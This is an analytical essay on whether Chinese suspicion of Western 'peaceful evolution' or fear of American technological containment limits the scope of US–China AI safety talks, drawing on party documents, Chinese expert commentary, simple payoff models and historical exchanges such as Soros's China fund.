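| Document No. 9, April 2013 | General Office of the party's Central Committee | Party, state and army bodies | Western embassies, consulates, media and NGOs; the internet; lectures, seminars and university classes |
| "Silent Contest", June 2013 | National Defense University | Probably officers and officials | Military exchanges, consular work, foundations, scholarships, foreign help with grassroots elections, social media |
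| National Security Law, July 2015 | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | All state bodies, organizations and citizens | "Foreign forces" in general, religion, harmful culture |
| White paper, May 2025 | Chinese government | Foreign and Chinese public | Promotion of democracy, human rights and "universal values" |

The General Office's Document No. 9 listed seven ideological dangers, including constitutional democracy, civil society and Western ideas of journalism. It accused Western diplomats, journalists and NGOs of cultivating "anti-government forces" inside China. It also predicted that as long as the party keeps power and holds to its own form of socialism, "the position of Western anti-China forces to pressure for urgent reform won't change". That prediction depends only on party rule, whatever a foreign sponsor says or leaves unsaid. But the document was about channels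 for political ideas and did not mention scientific cooperation, so officials would have to extend its warning to cover a meeting about AI accidents.

The film "Silent Contest" comes closer to discussing technical contact. It accuses the United States of weakening China through military exchanges, consular work and Fulbright scholarships, and also objects to electronic music and luxury brands (Goldkorn, *Silent Contest*). It counts communication between the two armed forces during a crisis among the American tactics, although leaders of both countries had publicly called for it. Liu Yazhou, the university's political commissar, says in the film that American elites want to draw China into their own economic and political system, and that they believe "only by approaching, contacting and accepting China" can they undermine it with little effort. On this reasoning, a friendly offer is at least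 as suspicious as a hostile one, and leaving out any mention of democracy would not make it less so.

Denials do not reassure such readers either. When President Obama said that the United States did not seek to contain China, Colonel Liu Mingfu answered, in a passage quoted in The Washington Times, that refusing to recognize China as a democratic country was itself "political containment". By Liu's standard, a foreign sponsor would have to call China a democracy to prove good faith, so staying silent about China's political system would not be enough.

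The National Security Law turned this suspicion into legal duties. Article 15 commits the state to preventing and punishing infiltration and subversion by foreign forces. Article 59 sets up security reviews for foreign investment, core technologies and information technology products. Article 52 requires every government department to promptly report any information bearing on national security that it comes across in its work, so a science official who hosts foreign researchers must report any such information learned from the visit. But Article 10 calls for "vigorous security exchange and cooperation" with foreign governments, so the legislators evidently thought the state could work with foreign governments while suspecting foreign forces.

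The white paper appeared on May 12, 2025 (von Sydow, *Sources of instability*, 2025). In it, the government calls political security the "lifeline" of national security. It lists 20 fields that national security covers, including AI, and says that it approaches security in every other field from the standpoint of political security. Officials must also "prevent nonpolitical risks from evolving into political threats". The Chinese version, but not the English, adds that they should avoid "cross-infection" between fields, a phrase that likens Haas's spillover to a disease.

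Yet these texts let officials distinguish among foreigners. The General Office and the government both blamed "anti-China forces" in the West, a narrower group than all Westerners. Jiang Zemin, who led the party from 1989 to 2002, called peaceful evolution the long-term goal of "some people in the United States". If only some Americans are subverters, officials have to decide which ones, and a sponsor's published hopes are an obvious place to look. Officials can therefore hold a fixed belief about the West in general and still keep an open mind about a particular laboratory or university. This is a serious gap in the case that Beijing's suspicion is constant, because AI safety talks depend on its approval of particular partners.

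### How the suspicion became institutional

Matthew Johnson argues in Sinopsis' *Safeguarding socialism* that the doctrine goes back to Mao's reading of American policy and that each later generation of leaders has reproduced it. When the party's legitimacy comes under strain, they blame an outside ideological attack and tighten control over culture and information. Deng told the party in 1979, as he was opening the economy, that China remained in an "international struggle" with imperialism. In 1996 the Central Committee under Jiang warned of foreign plots to "Westernize" and "divide" China, and the government repeated both words in its 2025 white paper. In 2003 Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, became the first top leader to speak of "cultural security". Xi created a National Security Commission in January 2014, which he chairs.

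The political scientist Sheena Greitens (2023) writes in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress* that this structure now includes subordinate security commissions down to the county level. Their central task is political security, and the doctrine calls for officials to act before a threat develops. A host therefore can't show that an exchange is safe just by showing that it has done no harm so far. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm*, the government was spending more on internal security than on its armed forces by the time of the 2022 party congress.

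Incentives within the bureaucracy probably strengthen the habit. Greitens writes that local officials can measure economic growth but have only vague, subjective standards for success in protecting national security. An official judged by such standards has good reason to turn down a harmless foreign visitor, since nobody will learn what the visit would have achieved. Such officials would stay cautious even if every American sponsor stopped talking about democracy.

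Still, institutions are a better explanation for why suspicion lasts than for how much a particular statement adds to it. A large security service can also read more foreign essays. If its officers use them to decide which partners are acceptable, its growth would make outsiders' declared hopes matter more.

### Whether party leaders believe it

Party leaders' private communications are better evidence of what they fear than their public statements, because they could profess a fear of subversion in public just to rally citizens or embarrass Washington. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) notes that the General Office did not intend Document No. 9 for public distribution. The journalist Gao Yu later confessed on television to leaking a "highly confidential document", and the Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts* reports that her lawyer all but acknowledged it was Document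 No. 9. A televised confession is poor evidence of what a prisoner did, but the authorities' pursuit of the leak suggests that they had not written the text for foreign readers.

When ChinaFile published the translation, its editors were unsure whether the circular represented the views of one faction or the whole leadership. The covering note records that the central leadership approved it, and Johnson finds the contents strikingly similar to a Central Committee resolution and to articles in party journals from before Xi took over. The circular is therefore unlikely to express a minority view. A leaked outline of Xi's August 2013 speech to propaganda officials describes a long struggle against Western "cultural infiltration", but nobody has authenticated the outline.

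A conversation from October 1989 also supports this view. Two senior Chinese leaders, Qiao Shi and Wan Li, met visitors from the East German ruling party. In the record that Sinopsis quotes, the Chinese side said that imperialism had hoped to use "peaceful change" and ideological infiltration, together with enemies at home, against Chinese socialism. The Chinese leaders had no foreign public to impress. They had reason to justify the killings of that June to an ally, but they also blamed the party's neglect of political work and the mistakes of its ousted general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, which makes their account sound less like a prepared excuse.

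The white paper is weaker evidence. Von Sydow points out that Chinese white papers are tools of public communication, and that this one is specific about external threats but more ambiguous about domestic ones. The Chinese version acknowledges that other countries still control some key technologies and that the economic recovery is not yet secure. The English version omits both admissions but keeps the accusations of Western infiltration and sabotage. The drafters seem to have wanted foreign readers to see the accusations but not the weaknesses, which would fit a sincere warning and diplomatic pressure equally well.

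"Silent Contest" is awkward evidence for a different reason. On October 31, 2013, the defense ministry's spokesman refused to comment on the film, which then disappeared from Chinese websites. Its makers cited surveys by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and their own university, which found that most ordinary people and officials had no precise knowledge of American "political plots". Qu Xing, who headed the China Institute of International Studies, warns in the film that this ignorance could leave the country unprepared at a crucial time. If the surveys were right, the generals were trying to spread a fear that many of their colleagues did not yet share, at least in any detail.

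Some Chinese critics thought the foreign threat served as a weapon in domestic arguments. He Weifang, a law professor at Peking University whom the film attacks by name, called it "extremely ridiculous" and complained that its makers blamed even corruption on an American conspiracy. Boehler reports in *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire* that Yang Tianshi, a senior scholar who advised the State Council, wrote that the drafters of Document No. 9 had mistaken legitimate calls for reform for the work of hostile forces. Leaders can both believe in a threat and exploit it, and these criticisms don't show how much they do of each. The balance matters for AI talks because a leader who mainly exploits the threat can set it aside when he wants an agreement, whereas one who believes in it will want close supervision even then.

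Chinese leaders also have evidence of foreign interference that doesn't depend on what foreigners say they hope for. Greitens notes that Xi came to power shortly after Chinese authorities reportedly broke up a network of American intelligence informants, and that in July 2023 the CIA's director publicly acknowledged efforts to rebuild such networks. Recruiting spies is different from trying to liberalize a country, but the Chinese service that hunts for spies is also concerned with subversion, and its officers would understandably not take a foreign institute's stated purposes at face value.

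### Who in the Chinese state holds the fear

Most of the written evidence comes from party, army and security bodies. In 1999 the Ministry of State Security's journal published an article on "cultural infiltration" as a way dominant powers threaten other countries. A think tank affiliated with the ministry now hosts the country's main research center on Xi's security doctrine. Greitens reports that in 2023 the ministry, rather than the economic regulators, was said to be leading a crackdown on foreign firms. She expects different agencies to weigh security and development according to their own missions, which would leave the science ministry more open to foreign contact than the security services.

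That is a reasonable expectation, but direct evidence for it is thin. Some in the foreign-policy establishment certainly share the suspicion, since the institute that Qu headed belongs to the foreign ministry. When the *Global Times* asked him about the film, he confirmed the interview but declined to discuss it. His one appearance can't show how common his view was among diplomats. There is even less evidence about the science ministry, which issued none of the four texts. Its officials may worry less about subversion, or writing about ideology may just not be their job. The General Office did address Document No. 9 to the central ministries, and the National Security Law binds them all.

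If officials do disagree, a security officer who wants to block a joint project hardly needs to quote an American essay, because he can already cite a law, a Central Committee circular and Xi's instructions. The essay would help him most where the doctrine is vague, for example on whether testing AI models counts as an ideological matter.

### Why openness has varied

Beijing admitted foreign foundations and scholars in the 1980s, and decades later it put foreign NGOs under police supervision. That change is hard to explain if its suspicion never changes. Defenders of the view reply that the party's belief about Western intentions has stayed the same, while its sense of its own vulnerability has varied. Leaders who feel secure can admit people they distrust, because they expect little damage.

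We can add Beijing's sense of vulnerability to the previous section's example by multiplying the damage from a subverter by a number *v*, which was 1 before. If *p* is the probability that the partner seeks subversion, narrow talks are then worth 4 − 2*pv*, medium talks 7 − 10*pv* and wide talks 9 − 30*pv*. When *p* is 0.9 and *v* is 1, Beijing does best with narrow talks. If *v* falls to 0.3 and *p* stays the same, narrow talks are worth 3.5, medium talks 4.3 and wide talks 0.9, so Beijing chooses medium talks even though it trusts its partner no more than before.

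The reply somewhat weakens the view it defends. Starting from 0.9, a declaration raises *p* to about 0.96 and silence lowers it to about 0.82. If *v* lies between roughly 0.39 and 0.46, Beijing chooses medium talks after silence and narrow talks after a declaration. If *v* lies between about 0.10 and 0.12, it chooses wide talks after silence and medium talks after a declaration. Both ranges are small, so on these numbers a declaration would seldom change Beijing's choice, but it can do so even when the government is already deeply suspicious.

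The party's favorite example of vulnerability is the Soviet collapse. The film "Silent Contest" argued that infiltration and sympathy for Western ideas destroyed the Soviet Union and so ended the Cold War, whereas many Western accounts begin with a failing economy or an expensive arms race. A September 2011 article in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, similarly traced the Soviet party's downfall to a failure to resist harmful ideologies and recommended "timely and effective counterattacks" against peaceful evolution. On this reading, military strength is no protection, because the Soviet Union fell with its army and nuclear weapons intact. "Silent Contest" concluded that the greater danger comes from inside, which makes party discipline at least as important as keeping foreigners out.

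The color revolutions and the Arab uprisings of 2011 added the fear of sudden collapse. An essay in the China Leadership Monitor reports that events at home and abroad after 2000 persuaded many in Beijing that their security policy was inadequate. According to Johnson's account in Sinopsis, Hu's report to the 2007 party congress was relatively calm about ideology. In December 2008 more than 300 Chinese citizens signed Charter 08, a call for democratic reform and an end to one-party rule. Protesters brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, and calls for a "Jasmine Revolution" followed in China. By January 2012 Hu was writing in *Qiushi* that international forces were stepping up plots to Westernize and divide the country. That May, in another party journal, the researcher Ren Jie listed academic exchanges, the Ford Foundation and the Fulbright Program among the means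 of "cultural infiltration".

Johnson is almost certain that the Arab Spring drove this change. No American statement of hopes for China set it off, although Washington's public sympathy for the Arab protesters may have added to the alarm. The sequence supports the idea that the party's sense of vulnerability rises and falls with events. It also means we don't have to infer that vulnerability solely from the party's tightening of control, which would be circular. The fit is imperfect, since the calm 2007 report came only a few years after the uprisings in Georgia and Ukraine.

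A government that feels vulnerable can also respond in more than one way. Deng answered the Soviet collapse by opening China further, over the objections of Chen Yun's allies, and exchange with the West grew in the years when the fear should have been greatest. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security Consolidating a Protective Barrier Around the State* describes a three-decade era, now over, in which the whole party-state revolved around economic growth. Xi told the legislature in March 2023 that security is the foundation of development. If his predecessors distrusted foreigners but put up with them because the economy needed them, then Beijing's openness depended more on what it could gain than on trust.

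## The case that interests decide and containment is the greater worry

If earlier Chinese leaders tolerated foreigners they distrusted because the economy needed them, a sponsor's political hopes may matter less than what China would gain or lose from talks. On this view, Beijing cooperates when it gains enough, as when it joined the World Trade Organization even though many American supporters of its entry expected membership to liberalize the country. It also holds that Beijing mainly suspects Washington will use AI safety talks to slow Chinese technology.

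Talks could have that effect even if every participant sincerely cared about safety. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind American ones and both countries agree to halve their pace. China would need a year to reach the level the Americans have today, and the Americans would keep the advantages of that level for twice as long. Shared standards could also hold China back if Americans wrote them around their own models and tests. Inspections could reveal how a Chinese company had trained its model, and a failed inspection could give Washington grounds for banning the model.

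Beijing may also see less to gain from AI safety talks than Western advocates do. Lily Kuo writes in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times, that computer scientists in Silicon Valley fear an AI that nobody can stop. Beijing, she writes, could respond by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible. Officials who think that way would see little point in joint research on controlling advanced AI, and they might leave it off the agenda even if they did not suspect American motives.

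Talks also have more obvious benefits. They could help both countries guard against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and they confer status. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as a peer competitor for the first time.

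### What Chinese experts asked for

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has written more than most on how the two countries could work together. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, March 2026), she reported a belief in China that American talk of AI security hides an intent to contain the country's development. She also wrote that Western security thinkers expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese ones more often require trust before they cooperate. The Chinese view is close to the reverse of functionalism, in which the shared task comes before trust.

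Xiao thought AI might justify an exception, because an out-of-control system could harm both countries. She proposed limited technical cooperation that would not presuppose "value convergence or institutional integration". The phrase excludes both the liberalization that some Western advocates hope for and the integration that Haas described, though she accuses nobody of pursuing either. This is the closest she comes to discussing peaceful evolution.

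In May she called a sweeping framework unrealistic and asked for work in "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared", according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Her examples were exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, joint or parallel exercises, a common vocabulary and a way to communicate about incidents.

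Her conditions were more concrete by September. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and to stop presenting every development in AI as part of their rivalry. In return she offered a fairly long agenda, including cyberattacks, biological misuse, testing before release, disinformation, the protection of children and the effects of AI on jobs. By "narrow" she seems to mean that each subject is well defined and requires neither side to give up an advantage. She also conceded that Beijing had not published its own agenda, which left Washington to propose many of the items. Washington may therefore be partly responsible if the talks turn out narrow.

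One passage in the September article is harder to classify. Xiao wants researchers to have safe venues, perhaps in third countries, where they can disagree without facing political or regulatory consequences or making their future travel harder. She doesn't say which government might impose those consequences, and the description would fit both American visa officers and the Chinese security services.

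Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan, was blunter about what China would refuse. In the state-run *China Daily*, Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, wrote that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into review frameworks that the United States had defined alone. It could support compatible formats for evaluating models and exchanges on testing methods. It could not accept American test results as an international standard, or evaluations that served as a pretext for "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.)

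Cai also warned against using AI security to justify treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of talent as security matters. "Silent Contest" counted scholarships among America's weapons, and a party journal did the same with academic exchanges, but Cai wants Washington to keep such contacts open. Someone who mainly feared peaceful evolution would be unlikely to ask for this.

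In August she gave Chinese readers a similar account in the news site Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She said that core model capabilities, training data, advanced chips and military uses were unlikely to become a focus of cooperation soon, though she thought preventing military miscalculation was the most urgent task. The subjects she considered suitable carry cross-border risks that no country can handle alone, and they don't require either side to open its most sensitive technology.

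Cai's exclusions follow the commercial and military value of the technology. Someone worried about subversion would probably exclude contact between people and anything that touches public opinion, but she includes detecting deepfakes (fake recordings made with AI) and tracing where content came from. This is the best evidence in the experts' writing that containment is the greater worry, but it is limited because Cai doesn't set Beijing's agenda and censors can also use tools that trace content. American negotiators would also refuse to open their weights or chip designs, so talks confined to her list could reflect either government's caution.

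Other experts would go further than Xiao. According to aisafetychina, her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed detailed rules for AI in nuclear command, along with cooperation on employment, climate change and public health.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who regularly takes part in unofficial AI talks, also blames American technology policy. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) distinguished two levels of Chinese concern about AI safety, the risks of present applications and those of future systems, and added geopolitical interference as a third. She wrote that American efforts to block China's technological progress had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she urged countries to cooperate against catastrophic risks.

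Her reflections on that conference do show a suspicion of friendly words. According to *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference*, she heard "harsh intent in gentle words" in Secretary of State Marco Rubio's courteous speech to Europeans. The makers of "Silent Contest" viewed American friendliness in much the same way. But Fu thought Rubio wanted Europe to fall into line with Washington, and the American pressures on China she mentioned were tariffs and technology restrictions.

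### The charge that safety is a blockade

Chinese state media make the same complaint more harshly, and they often treat safety and security, which are one word in Chinese (*anquan*), as a single American pretext. In June 2026 People's Daily Online (2026) interviewed Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. Li said some Americans were stretching national security to justify containment and rally allies against China. Even this security specialist, speaking to foreign readers, did not mention subversion. Chen Qi of Tsinghua came closer to raising it when he called AI "inherently politically sensitive" and said the two countries' different political systems made their concerns understandable. He recommended starting with "non-sensitive areas".

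A July commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, extended the charge to measures that many safety researchers would consider ordinary precautions. In June the US Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models, barring all foreigners from them for a time, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to partners vetted by the government. In *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* (roughly, "Who is the real supervillain of global AI?"), Hu Dingkun (2026) argued that Washington was creating a "technology gap" in the name of safety to keep the best tools for itself. The commentary, which was concerned with access to technology, is slight evidence about a ministry whose views on subversion are otherwise hard to find.

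Chinese commentators had many restrictions to point to that summer. CCTV News' *美国筑起AI墙* (roughly, "America builds an AI wall"; 2026) reported that Washington had added nearly ten Chinese AI companies, along with universities and research institutes, to its blacklists within about two months. The Pentagon listed the robot maker Unitree one week after Nvidia announced a joint design with it. It did so partly because China's industry ministry had once given Unitree an award for specialized small firms. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan, told the broadcaster that American politicians wanted a monopoly on AI because it would bring a monopoly on knowledge, wealth and power.

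Amodei's September essay then let critics quote his own statement of intent. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him predicting that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Xiao told the newspaper that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheap Chinese open-source models. The Chinese-language commentary that Beijing Daily reposted as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) (roughly, "Aimed at Chinese AI: America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script") objected to his proposals on chips, on copying the outputs of American models and on the theft of weights. Like the official replies, it did not address his hope for democracy.

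Xie Hui (2026) draws the clearest link between containment and the scope of talks in *中国AI威胁论* ("The 'China AI threat' theory"). She wrote that describing Chinese progress as a threat, and widening the technology blockade on that basis, would deepen distrust and might shrink the space for safety dialogue. Xie works at the China Institute of International Studies, whose head had warned against American plots in "Silent Contest" thirteen years earlier.

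### Whether the writers leave subversion out

Experts who write in English for foreigners have reasons to avoid regime security. Raising it makes the party look fragile and would probably end a conversation with American readers, while a complaint about unfair technology controls wins sympathy in many countries. If that explains their silence, articles in Chinese for Chinese readers should contain more about subversion.

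On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, set out six risks from AI in a magazine on internet policy. According to JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a financial news site, he put political security first. He warned that "hostile forces" were using deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumors cheaply and wage "cognitive warfare" against China. His fourth risk was that certain countries would use national security as a pretext for blacklists and technology controls.

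| Source | Readers | Main complaint | Fear of political change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu, February 2025 | Foreign | American efforts to block Chinese technology | None |
| Xiao, March 2026 | Foreign | Containment behind talk of security | A trace, in "value convergence" |
| Cai, May 2026 | Foreign | Reviews defined by the US alone | None |
| People's Daily Online, June 2026 | Foreign | "China threat" stories that justify containment | A trace, in Chen Qi's remarks |
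| Hu Dingkun, July 2026 | Chinese | Safety as a pretext for withholding models | None |
| CCTV News, August 2026 | Chinese | Security as an excuse for monopoly | None |
| Cai to Guancha.cn, August 2026 | Chinese | Ever wider technology controls | None |
| Xiao, September 2026 | Foreign | Sanctions and rivalry that spoil dialogue | None stated |
| Beijing Daily, September 2026 | Chinese | A slowdown designed to hold China back | None |
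| Chen Yixin, in JRJ, September 2026 | Chinese | Hostile propaganda, spying, technology controls | Yes, first of six risks |
| Xie, September 2026 | Chinese | A blockade that shrinks room for dialogue | None |

Five of the six Chinese-language texts in the table leave subversion out, so a foreign audience can't be the whole reason for omitting it. Hu Xijin (2026), a commentator and former editor of the *Global Times*, had a particularly good opportunity to raise it. On September 9, in *美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* (roughly, "The Americans are truly desperate"), he told Chinese readers that the CIA's deputy director had declared private Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for espionage. Hu treated this as economic spying meant to preserve an American lead. He concluded that the two countries should talk, but that China must prepare to retaliate.

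Censorship weakens this comparison, because newspapers may avoid the subject so as not to publicize foreigners' hopes. Chen, whose ministry deals with subversion, could discuss the fear more freely than a professor. The order of his list may also reflect party doctrine, which puts political security first, more than his own ranking of the dangers.

Chen's version of the fear also has little to do with talks. He worried about what hostile people might do with AI, and the summary contains no warning that safety dialogues are a channel for infiltration. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, observed that Beijing was warning of AI's threat to political stability while dismissing American appeals to slow down. The essay's opening, as translated in Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes AI as an arena of great-power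 rivalry and calls for self-reliance, so the minister most responsible for political security also worried about losing the race.

Some in the party may see containment and "peaceful evolution" as a single threat. Dulles and Amodei both expected outside pressure to hasten political change. A Chinese official who takes such plans seriously could regard a chip ban as the economic part of a campaign against party rule. His public complaints about containment could then be about the whole campaign.

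### Chips or promises

Beijing's response to different concessions would best show which fear is stronger. If it mainly fears containment, it would probably widen the talks in return for chips, market access or an end to blacklisting, and care little about promises regarding its political system. If it mainly fears subversion, such promises, if convincing, would probably matter more, and better access to chips would probably not persuade it to open its institutions.

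In the earlier example, *p* was the probability that the partner seeks subversion. Let *q* be the probability that it wants to use the talks to hold back Chinese technology. If both aims do equal damage, narrow talks are worth 4 − 2(*p* + *q*) to Beijing, medium talks 7 − 10(*p* + *q*) and wide talks 9 − 30(*p* + *q*).

A government that mainly fears containment might start with *p* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.5. It prefers narrow talks, worth 2.8, to medium ones, worth 1. A fully convincing promise not to interfere in Chinese politics would reduce *p* to zero, but narrow talks would still be worth 3 and medium ones only 2. A technology concession that reduced *q* to 0.2 would make medium talks worth 4 and narrow ones 3.4, so the agenda would widen. If the starting values were reversed, then of the two, only the political promise could widen the talks.

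If leaders hold a single belief about American hostility, this test can't separate the two fears. Suppose *p* and *q* are both 0.3 and any serious concession halves both. Either kind of concession would then move Beijing from narrow to medium talks.

Chips are also valuable to Beijing whatever it believes about American motives. If Washington licensed chips worth 2 to Beijing just for attending, Beijing would value each of the three kinds of talks 2 more and rank them in the same order as before. That could persuade Beijing to talk, but it would not widen the agenda. If Washington offered the chips only for wider talks, Beijing might accept while fearing subversion as much as before. A clearer test would be a concession that Washington made first, without tying it to the scope of the talks.

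The May 2026 summit came fairly close to such a test. Around that time, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the US Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none when the Fudan researchers wrote later that month. President Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips.

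The American terms were unattractive, so Beijing's caution is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that China would cooperate in exchange for chips. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. The sales would also have left China dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Chinese-made AI accelerators already had more than 41 percent of the domestic market in 2025. Beijing's caution therefore suggests that it wants technological independence more than any particular shipment, which is still a concern about containment.

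The same researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Beijing can count the chips that arrive but can't verify American intentions, so the comparison is unequal. A promise about China's political system might fail to widen the talks because Beijing didn't believe it, however much it feared subversion.

During the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to represent Washington in the dialogue, said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and then roll them out to the world. The Fudan researchers saw this as a bid to write global norms, though it could easily have been read as a hope for peaceful evolution, and they went on to recommend practical dialogue. Beijing agreed to the talks despite Bessent's remark, and even though Washington had recently accused Chinese companies of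 copying American models on an industrial scale and a congressional committee had advanced tighter controls on chipmaking tools. Bessent had not said, however, that he wanted to change China's government.

### Subversion as a convenient objection

Officials can also call a proposal subversive when they dislike it for other reasons. A company might not want inspectors to discover that it skipped safety tests, and a ministry might want to protect a domestic supplier. Admitting these motives would invite an argument about costs, but few colleagues would risk disputing a claim that inspectors threaten political security.

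Documented examples are easier to find for other security claims. Cai told Guancha.cn about a dispute over a data center in Utah, in which someone linked local opponents to China and later conceded that there was no evidence. She concluded that the security story had covered up a conflict of local interests. The same reasoning applies to China. Xiao reports that after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. The security concern may have been real, but Alibaba sells competing AI models, and the ban also kept its employees from relying on a rival's product.

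If Chinese leaders routinely used subversion as an excuse in public, Amodei's essay would have been an ideal occasion to do so. But the complaint in the published replies was about containment, which suggests that the charge of subversion is less useful in public than in internal arguments, where an official has to persuade superiors rather than win sympathy abroad.

One way to tell whether an objection is an excuse is to check whether it depends on the sponsor's politics or on how much China would have to concede. An official who sincerely fears subversion should distrust a harmless seminar run by an institute that promotes democracy more than a demanding inspection proposed by a partner with no interest in China's politics. One looking for an excuse would tolerate the seminar and call the inspection subversive. The comparison would work best with sponsors from several countries, because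 some officials distrust all Americans, and with requests that require different levels of concession from China.

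## How Beijing treated earlier exchanges that came with liberalizing aims

Long before anyone proposed AI safety talks, foreign sponsors of exchanges told Beijing that contact would change China. Their programs can be compared on five points: what aims the sponsors declared, how broad the exchange was, what Beijing did, what reason it gave, and what else could explain its response. Whether the programs made China freer is a separate question, because Beijing had to respond before anyone knew.

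### Soros's China fund

The financier George Soros named his first foundation, the Open Society Fund, after its aim. In *Underwriting Democracy*, Soros (1991) says its objective was to make open societies viable and help open up closed ones. In 1984 he started a joint foundation with the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. Hungary's government found the name "Open Society Fund" too controversial, so he created a separate Soros Foundation to deal with the government and openly kept awarding scholarships through the old fund.

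In 1986 the Hungarian foundation invited eighteen Chinese economists to study reform in Hungary and Yugoslavia. Soros then agreed with Chen Yizi, the head of a Beijing institute for economic reform, to set up a foundation in China on the Hungarian model. Bao Tong, the reform-minded secretary to Premier Zhao Ziyang, approved the plan immediately. The China Fund opened that October and nominally had complete autonomy. It approved 40 of more than 200 grant applications in its first year and 209 of more than 2,000 in its second.

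Bao's enemies in the party prepared a dossier accusing Soros of being a CIA agent and an anti-Communist conspirator. A high party council decided to close the fund and return the money. Zhao got the decision reversed, but Chen had to resign as co-chairman. An International Cultural Exchange Center, whose chairman turned out to be a senior security official, took over as the Chinese host.

This comes close to how a declared hope might narrow AI talks, because opponents inside the government used Soros's reputation against the officials who had approved his project. But the main charge was that he worked for the CIA, which he denied and which no statement of his aims could have settled. Bao responded with a lot of information about the other Soros foundations. Soros writes that this was not too difficult, because he had always been "very open about my intentions", so by his account candor helped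 the fund's defenders.

Accounts of the new host differ. *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled* (Ku, 2023) reviews a book by the analyst Alex Joske, who found that the host was a front led by a senior agent of the Ministry of State Security and used the connection with Soros to gain legitimacy at home and abroad. In *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* (2019), Soros said that the fund's opponents had asked the internal security agency to investigate, and that Zhao brought in an official from the external agency to protect himself. If so, Zhao, who supported the fund, put it under the secret police to save it, since the two agencies had equal rank and could not interfere in each other's affairs.

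Soros noticed problems at the fund before he learned who was in charge of it. On a visit to a mobile library that the fund supported, he watched uniformed children pose in a tableau to demonstrate its use. He later recalled that applicants began to stay away once they realized who was in charge, but applications rose tenfold in the second year, which suggests that this happened late or to fewer people than he remembered. A grant recipient finally told him in New York who was running the fund. The party had once decided to close the fund but supervised it instead, and Soros closed it himself, using Zhao's fall from power in 1989 as an excuse to suspend operations.

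After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests that June, Zhao's accusers called his permission for the fund treason, according to Chen, who had escaped abroad. Soros wrote to Deng Xiaoping offering to clear his name and to resume his support if China kept reforming. A party digest printed the letter, and he took this to mean that the charge had lapsed. The leadership did not renounce foreign contact. The resolution in which the legislature's standing committee endorsed the crackdown also asked the government to keep stressing opening to the outside world, according to Beijing Review's *Vol. 32, No. 29* (1989). In 2001 Soros proposed a private university to promote democratic values. He told Times Higher Education that he had met with "a really good reception" (*China could get Soros institution*, 2001), but the university never opened.

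Factional politics probably explains what happened in Beijing better than Soros's aims do. He had the same aims and model in Budapest, where his foundation survived several quarrels with the Communist authorities. In Beijing, his partners belonged to one side of a struggle that had already brought down the party's general secretary, Hu Yaobang, in January 1987. Soros concluded that China had no independent intelligentsia to run such a foundation, and that he should simply have given the money to Chen's institute.

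### Entry to the World Trade Organization

Few sponsors have stated a liberalizing hope as openly as President Clinton did on March 8, 2000, when he was seeking Congress's approval for permanent normal trade relations with China. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) said that by joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), China was agreeing to "import one of democracy's most cherished values, economic freedom". He predicted that people with the power to realize their dreams would "demand a greater say", and that the government would have fewer ways to control workers' lives as they left the state companies that had also provided their housing, schools and clinics. He compared Beijing's efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall.

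The American trade representative, Barshefsky (2000), had made a similar case the week before. She said in *USTR Barshefsky Remarks to Asia Society on China WTO Accession* that support for Chinese membership rested partly on "a broader long-term commitment to human rights and freedoms".

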